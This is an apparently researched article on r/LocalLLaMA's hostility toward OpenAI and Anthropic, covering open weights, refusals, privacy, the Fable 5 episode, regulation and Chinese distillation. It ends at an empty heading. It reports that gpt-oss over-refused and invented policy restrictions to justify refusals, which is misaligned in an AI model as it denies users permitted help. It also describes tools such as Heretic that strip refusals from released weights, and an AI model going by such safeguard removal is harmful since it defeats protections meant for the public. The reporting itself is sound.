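# r/LocalLLaMA's hostility toward OpenAI and Anthropic

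## The forum, the two companies and the name "ClosedAI"

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the discussion site Reddit for people who run large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on their own computers. It began in March 2023 and takes its name from LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released the month before. Widely read threads there are often hostile to two American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Posters complain that both companies keep their best models on their own servers and that the models decline requests users consider harmless. They also regard the companies' positions on regulation and on China as self-serving. How many of the forum's half a million members share these views is much harder to establish than the tone of the threads suggests.

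### Who takes part

For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected the forum's posts and comments from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025. They credit the first LLaMA with popularising local inference, which means running a model on one's own hardware. Software also helped. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that can run language models even on a laptop. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) considers Gerganov's influence on local models hard to overstate. Despite the forum's name, discussion soon expanded beyond LLaMA, and members now discuss any model they can run at home.

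After removing bots, one-word remarks and deleted items, Lee and colleagues had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments, from 61,408 commenters. By April 2025 the forum ranked in the top 1% of Reddit by size. The best available member count, from an undated tokenfeed digest page titled *r/LocalLLaMA hits 500k users, launches Discord for the serious crowd*, is over 500,000. The member and commenter counts come from different dates, so they can't give an accurate ratio, but joining takes one click and the gap is large enough that most members have almost certainly never posted or commented there.

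Those who do write include casual users, hobbyists and people who work in the industry. Some earn money from open models by selling customised versions or installing them on a client's premises. Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, calls the community "localmaxxers" and describes the appeal of local models to an academic. He wanted to process sensitive material, in his case jihadi propaganda, safely and cheaply, and in 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards to try.

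The forum's users have also changed. According to tokenfeed, the moderators opened a separate chat server because memes were crowding out technical talk. 0dev's *Community Reflection on r/LocalLLaMA's Shift from Niche Subreddit to Mainstream AI Hub* preserves a popular post from about September 2026 in which a user asked newcomers not to bring low-effort political outrage. Angry threads from 2026 may therefore come from rather different people than those from 2023.

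### What "open" means

Most of the quarrel is about weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, only through its maker's service or a partner's. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the maker publishes the training data and code. Qwen 3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is one example, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) ranks Qwen as the most used family of open models. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, requires the weights, the training code and information about the data, all under a free licence. GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research group EleutherAI, came with all three, and Lee and colleagues credit EleutherAI with first applying the term "open source" to a model of this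 kind.

Members of the forum disagree about what these words mean. Lee and colleagues found "purists" of two sorts. Some say a model is open source only if others could rebuild it from scratch, which requires the data and the training code. Others start from ordinary software licences, which have never required a programmer to supply every image or icon a program uses. They see weights as a similar component that users may supply themselves, so they count a system as open source if the code for running it is open.

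The "pragmatists" care about what they can do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone could afford to retrain it, and valued the weights far more. Another defended Meta, whose licences fall short of the strict definition, by saying "it's not like Meta owes it to anyone". The study is qualitative and does not count the two camps, but the pragmatists' position helps explain why the forum could thank Meta, a very large company with its own commercial motives, for a partial release. By their standard, OpenAI would be forgiven if it released good weights under a usable licence, even without publishing its training data.

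### Where "ClosedAI" came from

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit. They wrote in their founding statement that they would pursue digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) describes the original goal as bringing safety and transparency to the development of AI. Elon Musk, one of the founders, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI "was created as an open source" non-profit, that he had chosen the word "Open" for this reason, and that Microsoft now effectively controlled a company out for maximum profit. Musk is not a neutral source, since he had fallen out with the company and later sued it, but the change he complained of did happen. According to *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023), the leadership decided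 in March 2017 that non-profit status was no longer feasible, and by 2023 OpenAI was a "capped-profit" venture with heavy backing from Microsoft.

The mockery grew after OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. OpenAI published a 98-page technical report that omitted the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of training compute, the make-up of the data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and "safety implications". Ben Schmidt, an executive at Nomic AI, tweeted that there was no longer a case for calling the company "Open" AI. Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote that he did not mind the secrecy, but that the company should at least rename itself ClosedAI. Others made the same suggestion. Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival Stability AI, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open models,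 and changed the link on his Twitter profile to read "actuallyopenai.com".

All of this happened on Twitter, within about a week of the earliest forum posts that Lee and colleagues collected. Nothing indicates that r/LocalLLaMA coined the name, but members did adopt it. The AI News newsletter issue *not much happened today* (2025) covers a forum thread of 28–29 January 2025 in which some commenters urged a boycott of "ClosedAI" products.

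### What OpenAI has released, and its reasons for holding back

After releasing the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released no open-weight language model for about six years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time of GPT-4, defended the policy in an interview that Mollman quotes. He said of the earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that giving AI away made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, because at some point it would be easy to do great harm with such models. He expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. But he also said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Many companies wanted to do the same thing, and OpenAI did not want to help them. Mollman suggests a third possible motive that OpenAI did not give, legal liability for copyrighted training data. Sutskever did not reply when his interviewer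 asked whether the data included pirated material.

The forum's suspicion that safety talk covers a commercial interest has direct evidence behind it, at least for 2023, because OpenAI's own chief scientist, Sutskever, ranked the commercial reason first. His admission does not refute the safety reason, though. Lee and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that a company cannot recall weights once it has released them, and that people who hold them can train a model to stop refusing requests. Sutskever said the safety reason would matter more as models improved, and he could have believed this while worrying mostly about competitors at the time.

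On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the board about "open source strategy". He proposed soon releasing a model that was roughly as capable as GPT-3 and could run on consumer hardware, "before Stability or someone else does". He wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it harder for start-ups with the same idea to raise money. The email became public much later through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit between the two founders, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in July 2026.

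The model Altman described is very nearly the kind r/LocalLLaMA exists to use, but OpenAI did not release one until almost three years later. To a critic, the email is damaging in an unusual way, since in it Altman treats openness as a means of keeping others out of the field. It also shows that OpenAI's leaders thought the weights of a model at GPT-3's level were safe enough to release. That does not contradict what Sutskever said five months later, as he was talking about far more capable systems. The email cannot explain the forum's early hostility, because Altman wrote it before the forum existed and members had no access to it for years.

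Altman's best-known public remark on the subject came on 31 January 2025, the day before Reece (2025) wrote about it. He was answering questions on Reddit, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed ones. When someone asked about releasing weights, he made no promise but said that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history here". People tend to quote only that phrase. The full answer, which Willison (2025) preserves, adds that not everyone at OpenAI shared the view and that it was "not our current highest priority".

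About two months later, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, announced that the company would release "a very capable open language model", its first since GPT-2. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, he explained that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models (train them further on their own examples) for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Members of r/LocalLLaMA had been giving much the same reasons for two years. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and the official site of llama.cpp now offers it alongside Qwen and Google's Gemma.

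### Why the case against Anthropic is different

Anthropic has never released a language model's weights, according to localguy's *Anthropic Has Never Open-Sourced an LLM*, a short digest of a forum post from about February 2026, and no later release is known. The post contrasted Anthropic with Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, which have all released open-weight models. It added that even Claude's tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, is proprietary. The digest is a thin source and gives none of Anthropic's own reasons. The researchers' argument from irreversibility applies to Claude as it does to GPT-4, but it should not be attributed to Anthropic.

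Critics accuse OpenAI of going back on its word, and they can quote its name, its founders and its chief executive as evidence. The complaint in the post about Anthropic is that the company gives less than its competitors, not that it broke a promise. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss was at least a partial answer to its critics, though a late one. Anthropic has no broken promise of that kind to make good, but its record is worse than OpenAI's on what forum members can download.

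### How to read a thread

Much of the evidence about the forum's mood consists of threads and their scores, which Reddit calculates by subtracting downvotes from upvotes. A score reflects only the people who saw the post and voted, and they may have voted for a joke, a useful link or news as readily as for an opinion. A public dataset of the forum's posts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, runs from April 2023 to June 2025. The highest score in it is about 8,500, which is less than 2% of half a million members. The lowest is 0, so a post that voters hated can have the same score as one that nobody noticed.

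Popular threads are also a poor guide to what members usually talk about. The dataset lists 25 posts from about nine hours on 25 May 2023. One, announcing a new set of downloadable models, scored 463. None of the others scored above 48, and most asked for technical help, such as whether a program supports two graphics cards or what fits on a laptop. None of the 25 was about the conduct of OpenAI or Anthropic. A single day in 2023 is weak evidence about 2026, but someone who reads only the top threads would miss most posts like these. Comments have a similar bias. In the sample that Lee and colleagues drew for close reading, at least half of the 5,647 users had written exactly one comment, while a small core wrote a great deal.

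AI News credits its summaries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an Anthropic model wrote its recap of the "ClosedAI" thread, which had a score of 289 and 138 comments. The recap attributes the boycott call to "some" commenters without giving a number, and quotes none of them at length. Such summaries are also unreliable on facts. In the same issue, a summary of another Reddit thread refers to DeepSeek's "$5 million valuation", when the disputed figure was the cost of training a model.

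Researchers should therefore open the original threads where they can, though this has become harder. Willison (2025) reported that in August 2025 Reddit began to block the Internet Archive from saving individual posts and comments. The Hugging Face dataset keeps links, dates and scores, but it stops in June 2025. The text of seven of those 25 posts from May 2023 has already been removed or deleted.

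## What a study of the forum found about refusals and control

Lee and colleagues read long discussions on the forum and recorded the reasons members gave for preferring to run their own models. Most of the reasons concerned control over what a model will answer, who sees the conversation, and whether the model will behave the same way next month. Their data end in January 2025, but members made the same complaints in later disputes.

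### How the researchers chose what to read

The collection was too large to read closely, so the researchers first used software to sort the posts by subject. One program turned each post into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and another grouped posts with similar numbers. This produced 56 topics, and the researchers picked those related to openness, reasons for adopting open models and how members solve problems together. Their list of 23 includes a catch-all group of 23,123 posts, 44% of the total, that fitted none of the topics. They favoured posts with many comments and dropped any that dealt solely with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular consumer hardware. The first author alone then attached short labels to what people had written and grouped the labels into themes, though the whole team met regularly to question this coding.

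Lee and colleagues give two different sample sizes. In one place they say they analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments, which matches the 55 posts they used for openness and adoption plus the 79 they used for problem-solving. In another they describe a final sample of 124 posts and 14,813 comments. In the appendix, the posts selected from each topic add up to 132. One guess is that the smaller comment figure covers only comments that received a label, but that would not explain the three different totals for posts. A difference of ten posts probably doesn't affect the themes, but the counts attached to them are best treated as rough.

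This design is well suited to finding out what reasons members give, but it can't show how many members dislike OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers left out posts solely about closed models, which probably removed some of the angriest threads about both companies. They also warn that Reddit's users skew young and male, but they could not check this for the forum, where 99% of those who write display no "flair", the optional tag beside a username.

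### Members did not object to profit as such

The pragmatists were grateful to Meta even though they understood its motives. They knew that outside programmers had built tools around Llama that Meta would otherwise have had to pay for. One wrote that Meta was acting "not (just) out of the goodness of their hearts". Others described a familiar business tactic of giving one product away to earn more from the products that go with it. Lee and colleagues found that members did not consider such motives malicious as long as the company kept contributing. Some also defended Meta's restrictive licences, since their commercial limits are far above what an individual or even a typical business would earn from the model.

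The researchers labelled 94 passages as about openness as a business strategy, and only 7 as objections to companies that put profit first. Not all of the 94 are approving, and threads solely about ChatGPT might have produced more objections, but these numbers make a general dislike of business seem unlikely. The complaint about OpenAI was narrower. One member accused it of "trying to monopolize LLM tech" and credited rival companies' open weights with stopping it. Meta also wanted to make money, but its strategy gave members a model they could keep.

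### Refusals

Members criticised the "paternalistic" filters of closed models, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Many turned to "uncensored" fine-tunes, which are trained to stop refusing, for horror stories and erotic role-play. Several defended the role-play as harmless or as better than pornography. Another member claimed that uncensored models also reason better, but offered no test.

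These threads were more often about building tools or privacy than about refusals. Lee and colleagues applied the censorship label 34 times and the role-play label 42 times, compared with 129 for privacy and 219 for building tools. A thread only about ChatGPT's refusals would have fallen outside the sample, so 34 is likely an undercount. Still, refusals were clearly one of several reasons for running models locally.

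OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 helped test the complaint, because members could now download the weights. OpenAI released two models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and described them in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) as suited to consumer hardware. VentureBeat reported that developers' first reactions were split almost evenly. Testers at Techzine found the smaller model too restrained and judged that Google's Gemma and Mistral's models answered more readily. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* reported that gpt-oss refused too much and sometimes invented policy restrictions to justify a refusal. These reports are evidence about developers in general, since none of them describes r/LocalLLaMA in particular.

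People were still working to remove gpt-oss's refusals seven months after its release. In March 2026, a forum thread titled "Heretic has FINALLY defeated GPT-OSS with a new experimental decensoring method" reached a score of 685, according to AI Signal (2026), a digest of forum threads. Heretic is a free tool that edits a model's weights to suppress refusals. Its earlier method had left gpt-oss refusing 74 of the test requests, and the new one reduced that number sharply. Open weights had not ended the complaints about refusals, but they had given members a way to act on them. The complaints also extended beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2026 AI Signal listed a post, without naming the forum, from someone who had tried a small Gemma 4 model as an offline source of emergency advice and found that it refused to explain first aid.

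OpenAI had foreseen tools like Heretic. It said in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model to get round refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or "to revoke access". A company can do both with a hosted model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* and argues that OpenAI should not have released weights at all, and that it gave in to pressure and did something it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI defended the release by saying that it had tested the larger model and found it below what it calls "High" capability in each category of severe risk it tracks, including biological and chemical weapons.

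Members and their critics agree that a model's maker cannot control its weights after releasing them. Lee and colleagues observed that the users they studied wanted models their makers could not control. In June 2026 a project called Heretic Grimoire advertised a backup system that would keep uncensored models available "forever" by storing small recipe files from which anyone can rebuild a deleted model.

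The disagreement is over how much harm follows. Members argued that bad actors will exist whatever models are available, and one asked whether the absence of language models had ever prevented a scam. This argument is reasonable for a model that adds little to what a criminal can already do, and OpenAI's test results suggest gpt-oss was such a model for the gravest dangers. The argument is much weaker for a model that could give real help with a weapon or a cyberattack, because the number of people able to do harm would then depend on who could get the model. Members' views of the risk also varied. The researchers labelled 14 comments as describing high risk and 14 as describing low risk, though the high-risk comment they quote is about companion chatbots that isolate people and harvest their data.

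### Privacy

Privacy came up almost four times as often as censorship. One member did not want to send code and documents to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". Another worked on a tool that helps therapy patients talk through their problems, and needed to keep those conversations on local machines. A third found it easier to run a model locally than to arrange the contract that American health-privacy law requires before a company may handle patient records.

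In February 2026 Anthropic published an account of how it had detected companies training their models on Claude's outputs. The account was called "scary and dystopian" in a forum thread with a score of 506, because it showed how closely Anthropic could follow what customers did. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, and began to keep every prompt and answer for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. The newsletter AINews (2026) recorded a discussion in which commenters pointed out that some customers had designed their systems around the promise that nothing would be kept.

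Anthropic explained the change in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It expected people to keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and did not think any company could prevent all of them. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and catch the rest by monitoring, which requires records. It acknowledged that the policy had "real costs for us with customers". The explanation is coherent, but it offers little help to a therapist who isn't allowed to share the records. A company also can't monitor a model this way once it runs on someone else's computer. This is part of the safety case against releasing weights, and it is most of the reason these members want them.

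### Models that change without notice

The concern about control that Lee and colleagues describe also appeared in members' more practical complaints about things that had stopped working. One early ChatGPT user wrote that OpenAI "broke my workflows countless times" with updates they had not agreed to, so prompts that used to give reliable results gave wrong ones or none. Another sent the same prompt to the same API, the paid interface through which programs use a hosted model, and got wildly different answers.

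Local software also breaks. The researchers found members complaining that new versions of inference programs could no longer open older model files, and one developer started KoboldCpp, a separate version of llama.cpp, partly to offer something more stable. But members can keep using the old program and weights, while customers of a hosted service can only use what the company currently runs.

In spring 2026 many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, came to believe it had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported the suspicion that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save money or free computing power for a newer model, Mythos. Anthropic denied this, but said it had lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning. A week later it published a fuller account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the problem to three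 changes.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted the reasoning again at every turn, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. It withdrew the instruction after four days, when one of its tests showed that it reduced performance by 3%.

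The title of an r/LocalLLaMA thread with a score of 1,264 said that Anthropic "admits to have made hosted models more stupid", and the thread took this as proof that local models are needed. The title is wrong about the models. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had "real problems" behind them but that the models were not to blame, and Anthropic said that API customers were unaffected. AI Signal's summary of the thread refers to silent changes in reasoning effort, which is also too harsh, because Anthropic had explained the new default in a message inside the program and users could change it back. Users could not turn off the bug, however, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. The company wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Nothing in its account contradicts that, but it did deliberately lower the default, giving up some quality for speed, and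 it called this the wrong tradeoff.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic did announce that it would weaken some answers on purpose. Willison (2026) quoted the passage from the 319-page system card, the technical document published with Fable 5. Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were when users asked for help developing frontier language models, such as with training systems or AI chip design. It would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training, and users would see no sign of it. By contrast, Fable 5 visibly passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Anthropic reasoned that recent models could speed up their own development and that its terms already banned using Claude to build competitors. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

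In AINews's recap, the largest discussion of this was "Anthropic is intentionally nerfing Fable when asked to develop other LLMs", with an "activity" of 1,967. AINews doesn't define that figure, and its recap merges r/LocalLLaMA with a similar forum, r/localLLM, so it can't be compared with the scores above. Commenters objected far more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Several would have accepted an open refusal, but one described hidden weakening as "poisoning your code base". Others thought Anthropic was protecting its lead over competitors. A member in Lee and colleagues' sample had a similar worry before 2025, writing, "I want to know that the llm isn't augmented behind the API."

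Two commenters believed they had seen the safeguard in action. One said that Fable had cut a local model's working memory to 256 tokens (a few paragraphs of text) and then disparaged the model. The other said that Fable had invented figures when asked to analyse a local model's weights. Neither report is strong evidence, because models make such mistakes without any intervention, and Anthropic had said it was targeting frontier development, which does not include running a small model at home. But Anthropic had chosen to leave these users unable to tell an error from an intervention.

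Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said that visible safeguards encourage probing and so take longer to make robust, while invisible ones could be narrower and would catch fewer innocent requests. It had wanted to release the model quickly. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said, and apologised. From then on, flagged requests would visibly go to the weaker model, and API customers would receive a reason. Nathan Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, had criticised the company for listing its safety areas together and then handling one of them in a way that misled users. The change addressed his criticism, but the restriction itself stayed in place, so it did not address the objections of Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely, or of the commenters who suspected a commercial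 motive.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its launch. The US government had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the model for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, but said the one it had seen exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A later issue of AINews (2026) summarised a thread titled "The Fable 5 Blackout Proves It", with an activity of 424. The poster argued that spare servers in several regions don't help if the provider is not allowed to offer the model. A freelancer replied that some clients' data could not go to an outside service anyway, and another commenter advised downloading open models now, even without a computer that could run them yet.

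Anthropic had opposed the order, so the episode is weak evidence about the company's conduct. It better supports the members' argument about dependence, which holds whether the company or a government decides to cut off access. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, users regained access on 1 July, after 19 days. Anyone with a downloaded model could have kept using it throughout, though it would have been weaker than Fable 5.

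## How popular threads answered the companies on China and regulation

Some commenters on Fable 5 suspected Anthropic of protecting its lead in the name of safety. Members of r/LocalLLaMA had long had similar suspicions that AI laws were regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Lee and colleagues found critics who viewed "safety" as a front for regulatory capture and thought the real aims were a monopoly on data and central control of the technology. The suspicion extended to China policy, since Chinese companies make many of the open-weight models that members can run.

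### What the companies asked of lawmakers

The charge is about as old as the forum. In May 2023 Altman and other technology executives testified before Congress, and many later called for regulation. In response, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that people in Washington were "trying to figure out how to ban open-source A.I." and called such bans an attack on free speech (Fortune, 2023). His firm invests in AI companies, so he had a commercial interest too.

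Members' most specific complaint was about SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It required developers to be able to shut their models down, which members called a "kill switch". They thought this was incompatible with releasing weights, because a developer can't shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. That is true, but in the version that reached Newsom, the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. The bill also applied only to models that, in practice, cost more than $100 million to train. It would have affected members mainly by making a company like Meta more nervous about its next release. OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules should be federal, which doesn't fit theAI companies' supposed use of the bill to capture regulation. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom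 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Some members in Lee and colleagues' study thought that releasing weights could defeat regulation in advance, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once a model is everywhere. Others warned that if a law drove models off trusted sites such as Hugging Face, people would get them from "a random torrent" and run greater risks. That worry is reasonable for models already in circulation, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that applies before release.

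By June 2026 both companies had published detailed proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's was most detailed on preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. OpenAI said much less about which models the rules would cover, how to measure the danger, and who would assess it. Eight days later Anthropic published its own framework and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wanted the most capable models to face rigorous testing, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs do, and wanted releases "blocked or reversed" if they fell short, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

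Self-interest easily explains OpenAI's emphasis on preemption, since one federal law is cheaper to follow than many state ones. But overriding state laws would not obviously hurt people who release weights, and might spare them some trouble. Anthropic's proposal threatens them more, even though it would also bind Anthropic. A rich company can afford testing more easily than a small one. Anthropic could also obey a regulator's order to withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

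*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest had failed and that modest ones mirroring industry practice had become law. Regulatory capture would produce that pattern, but so would legislators settling for what they could pass. Also in June, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Critics had long feared that the big companies wanted licensing, but this version applied first to Anthropic and OpenAI.

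### January 2025: OpenAI accuses DeepSeek

In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained a competing model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. The r/LocalLLaMA thread with the calls to boycott "ClosedAI" (score 289) was a response to this accusation.

Commenters mostly argued about whether OpenAI was entitled to complain. According to the recap in AINews (2025), many found the accusation ironic because OpenAI had trained its own models on public data. Some saw DeepSeek as a "Robinhood" figure, and others thought OpenAI was using fear of China to hold back a competitor. A few doubted that OpenAI's terms of service would be enforceable in China, or argued that DeepSeek had broken no agreement because it had paid for the outputs.

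The argument from payment is weak, because paying customers are still bound by the terms of service. Whether a Chinese court would enforce those terms is a fair question, but it has no bearing on what DeepSeek did. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger, though it weakens OpenAI's standing to complain without refuting the accusation. Commenters on another forum, r/MachineLearning, were more careful. AINews' *Mistral Small 3 24B and Tulu 3 405B* (2025) summarised a thread there in which one commenter pointed out that OpenAI claims no copyright in its API's output and only forbids customers to train other models on it. On that account, DeepSeek may have broken a contract, but it would be wrong to call this theft.

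Members paid far more attention to the possibility of losing DeepSeek's models. A thread asking whether the United States would soon ban DeepSeek scored 1,371 and drew 863 comments. Many replied that a ban would be hard to enforce because anyone could already download the weights and run them offline, without sending data to China. They were right that a ban could not recall those copies, although it could still stop American businesses from using them openly. Several commenters called the idea protectionism and compared it to the treatment of TikTok.

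Not all members trusted DeepSeek either. When its founder promised that the company would not go closed-source, some commenters recalled that OpenAI had once made similar promises.

### Amodei's case for chip controls

The same week, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that DeepSeek's success made it more important to limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many people had drawn the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if a Chinese company could match American models for about $6 million, the limits had apparently failed.

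Amodei began his answer by saying that spending more on training produces a better model, and that each level of quality gets cheaper to reach as methods and hardware improve. He guessed that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. He said smarter models are so valuable that companies spend the savings on training them, so cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips.

He then compared DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", he wrote, so the popular contrast between $6 million and billions was wrong. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. With costs falling fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. Amodei judged V3 worse than the American models by about a factor of two on the cost curve, so the expected cost was as little as an eighth of theirs.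 He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a cost no lower than the trend predicted.

The arithmetic is sound. If "a few" means three to five, V3 cost between a fifth and an eighth as much as Sonnet. But the conclusion depends heavily on Amodei's guess that better algorithms bring a fourfold gain each year. He mentioned an earlier paper by his own team that put the gain at 1.68 times a year, and at that rate V3 would be well ahead of the trend. He had reasons to prefer the higher number, since the paper didn't count hardware gains and progress had probably sped up, but he was also the head of a company judging a competitor's model.

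According to press reports, DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought the major American companies had at most two or three times as many, so DeepSeek had not really managed without chips. He also thought the export controls had not failed, because he believed they were never designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and he thought smuggling on that scale would be very hard to hide. He argued that the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead if China could not get the chips, and he feared that China would direct more of its AI to military uses if it could.

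CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, partly supported the details. It said DeepSeek could only have obtained H100s, the best of the reported chips, through smuggling, but might well have bought its H800s legally before October 2023, when the United States banned those too. CSET also cited an analyst who thought it would take time and new generations of chips to tell how well the tighter limits were working. The analyst was more cautious than Amodei, who wrote that the controls were "actually working".

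How r/LocalLLaMA responded to the essay is unknown. AINews's recaps of the forum for 29 to 31 January include no thread about it (the second recap is in *o3-mini launches, OpenAI on "wrong side of history"*, 2025), but the recaps are selective, so members may still have discussed it.

There is also no known thread about Amodei's most quoted remark on the subject. In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei called this "crazy" in an interview, and in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) he compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Keeping chips from Chinese competitors could help Anthropic, but Amodei was also criticising the plans of one of his own backers. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia is a major investor in the company.

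### February 2026: the 24,000 accounts

Amodei's essay had taken no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Thirteen months later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing so, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to the AI Reddit Digest (2026), DeepSeek had asked Claude to explain its reasoning step by step, which produces useful training data, and had collected answers on politically sensitive subjects to train its own censorship. MiniMax had switched to new Claude models within 24 hours of their release.

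The r/LocalLLaMA thread on Anthropic's announcement scored 4,227, one of the highest scores on record for any dispute between the forum and either company. But the thread's title repeated the announcement, so it is hard to tell from the score what voters thought. AINews (2026) does not define its "activity" figure, but it lists 4,207 for the same thread, which suggests that the figure is close to a Reddit score.

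Other posts were more clearly about hypocrisy, including a meme captioned "Distillation when you do it. Training when we do it." (activity of 1,098) and a post titled "Hypocrisy?" (380). Commenters in the main thread also asked where Anthropic had got its own training data. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. That history leaves it badly placed to lecture others about taking things without permission. Many members are not much better placed, since fine-tunes popular on the forum have also used closed models' outputs.

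Any hypocrisy on Anthropic's part does not excuse the three Chinese companies, however. If Anthropic's account is accurate, they broke its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing models, and lied about who they were to do so. This allegation goes further than OpenAI's in 2025, because opening thousands of false accounts is deceptive whatever one thinks of distillation. Anthropic's case is least certain on copyright, because the companies copied Claude's answers and not its weights, whereas the books in the lawsuit had human authors with an established legal claim. Anthropic may have had the stronger position over the accounts even if it had the weaker one over the books.

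One user, in a post with a score of 617, thought Anthropic did not care about distillation and wanted to persuade investors and the US government that Chinese open models could not compete without stealing. The user was right that the accusation would be useful in Washington. By July Amodei was citing distillation as a way for China to "partially evade chip bans" and asking for a government crackdown. But that doesn't show that Anthropic was indifferent to the copying, which directly threatens its income. The accusation also complicated his case for chip limits, because the limits achieve less if China can gain more by copying. He answered that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

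Another post, with a score of 214, argued that the real contest is between closed and open AI, and that talk of America against China serves to justify lobbying and investment. That view makes sense for someone choosing a model to run at home, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry about what a government might do with a powerful model, a worry that applies whether or not the weights are public.

### July 2026: the open-weights letter

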